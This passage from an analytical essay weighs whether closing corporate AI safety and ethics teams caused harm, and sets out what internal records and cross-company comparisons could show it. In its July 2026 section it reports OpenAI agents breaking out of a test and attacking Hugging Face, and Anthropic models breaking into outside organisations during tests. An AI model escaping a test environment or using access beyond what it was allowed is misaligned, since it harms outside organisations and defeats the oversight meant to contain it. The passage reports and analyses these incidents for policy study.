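Another team of advisers might have changed the decision at OpenAI, where the testers could not say exactly what was wrong. It would have been much less likely to do so at xAI, where the owner wanted fewer limits.

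### July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, before the reported date of the Preparedness team's disputed closure, so the closure cannot have caused it. Constantin's article emphasizes the timing because the two events were within weeks of each other.

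Anthropic's incidents weaken any argument that such failures came from the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, even though that team worked on controlling very capable AI. Anthropic had not closed its safety teams, and it had hired Jan Leike and John Schulman from OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

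A strong safety team is therefore not enough to prevent such incidents, though it may make them rarer or less serious. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, so that attack looks worse than anything Anthropic disclosed. Incident counts can also be misleading, because a company with good safety staff is more likely to find and report its own failures.

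### Evidence that would identify an effect

Dated internal warnings from both before and after a closure would help most. Meta's messages show who objected to the chatbots, when, and how managers answered. A researcher with similar messages from 2021, when Responsible Innovation was still open, could check whether objections came earlier in a product's development then and whether managers accepted more of them.

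Researchers could answer the same question for Google using its review logs, which would show how early reviewers saw each product, what changes they asked for and how many the product team made. If product teams made a smaller share of the requested changes after January 2024, for products of the same kind, the split probably did some damage. If they made a larger share, Google was right that the work belonged in a larger department.

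Comparisons between companies need figures from before and after the closure. Suppose a company that closed its team went from two serious faults a year to six, while a similar company that kept its team went from two to five. The second company's increase suggests that three of the first company's four extra faults would have happened anyway, and with numbers this small, the fourth could be chance. The method also assumes that the two companies would have changed in the same way without the closure, which is doubtful if one of them closed its team because it was in more of a hurry.

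Comparing similar products within one company would be fairer, because they share the same executives and pressure. Some Microsoft product teams had worked closely with the Ethics and Society team, and others had had little contact with it. If the closure did harm, the products that had relied on the team most should have got worse compared with the rest.

Courts may be the most likely source of such records. New Mexico obtained Meta's messages because its attorney general sued. But a plaintiff shows the court the documents that help its case, and a researcher would also need the rest.
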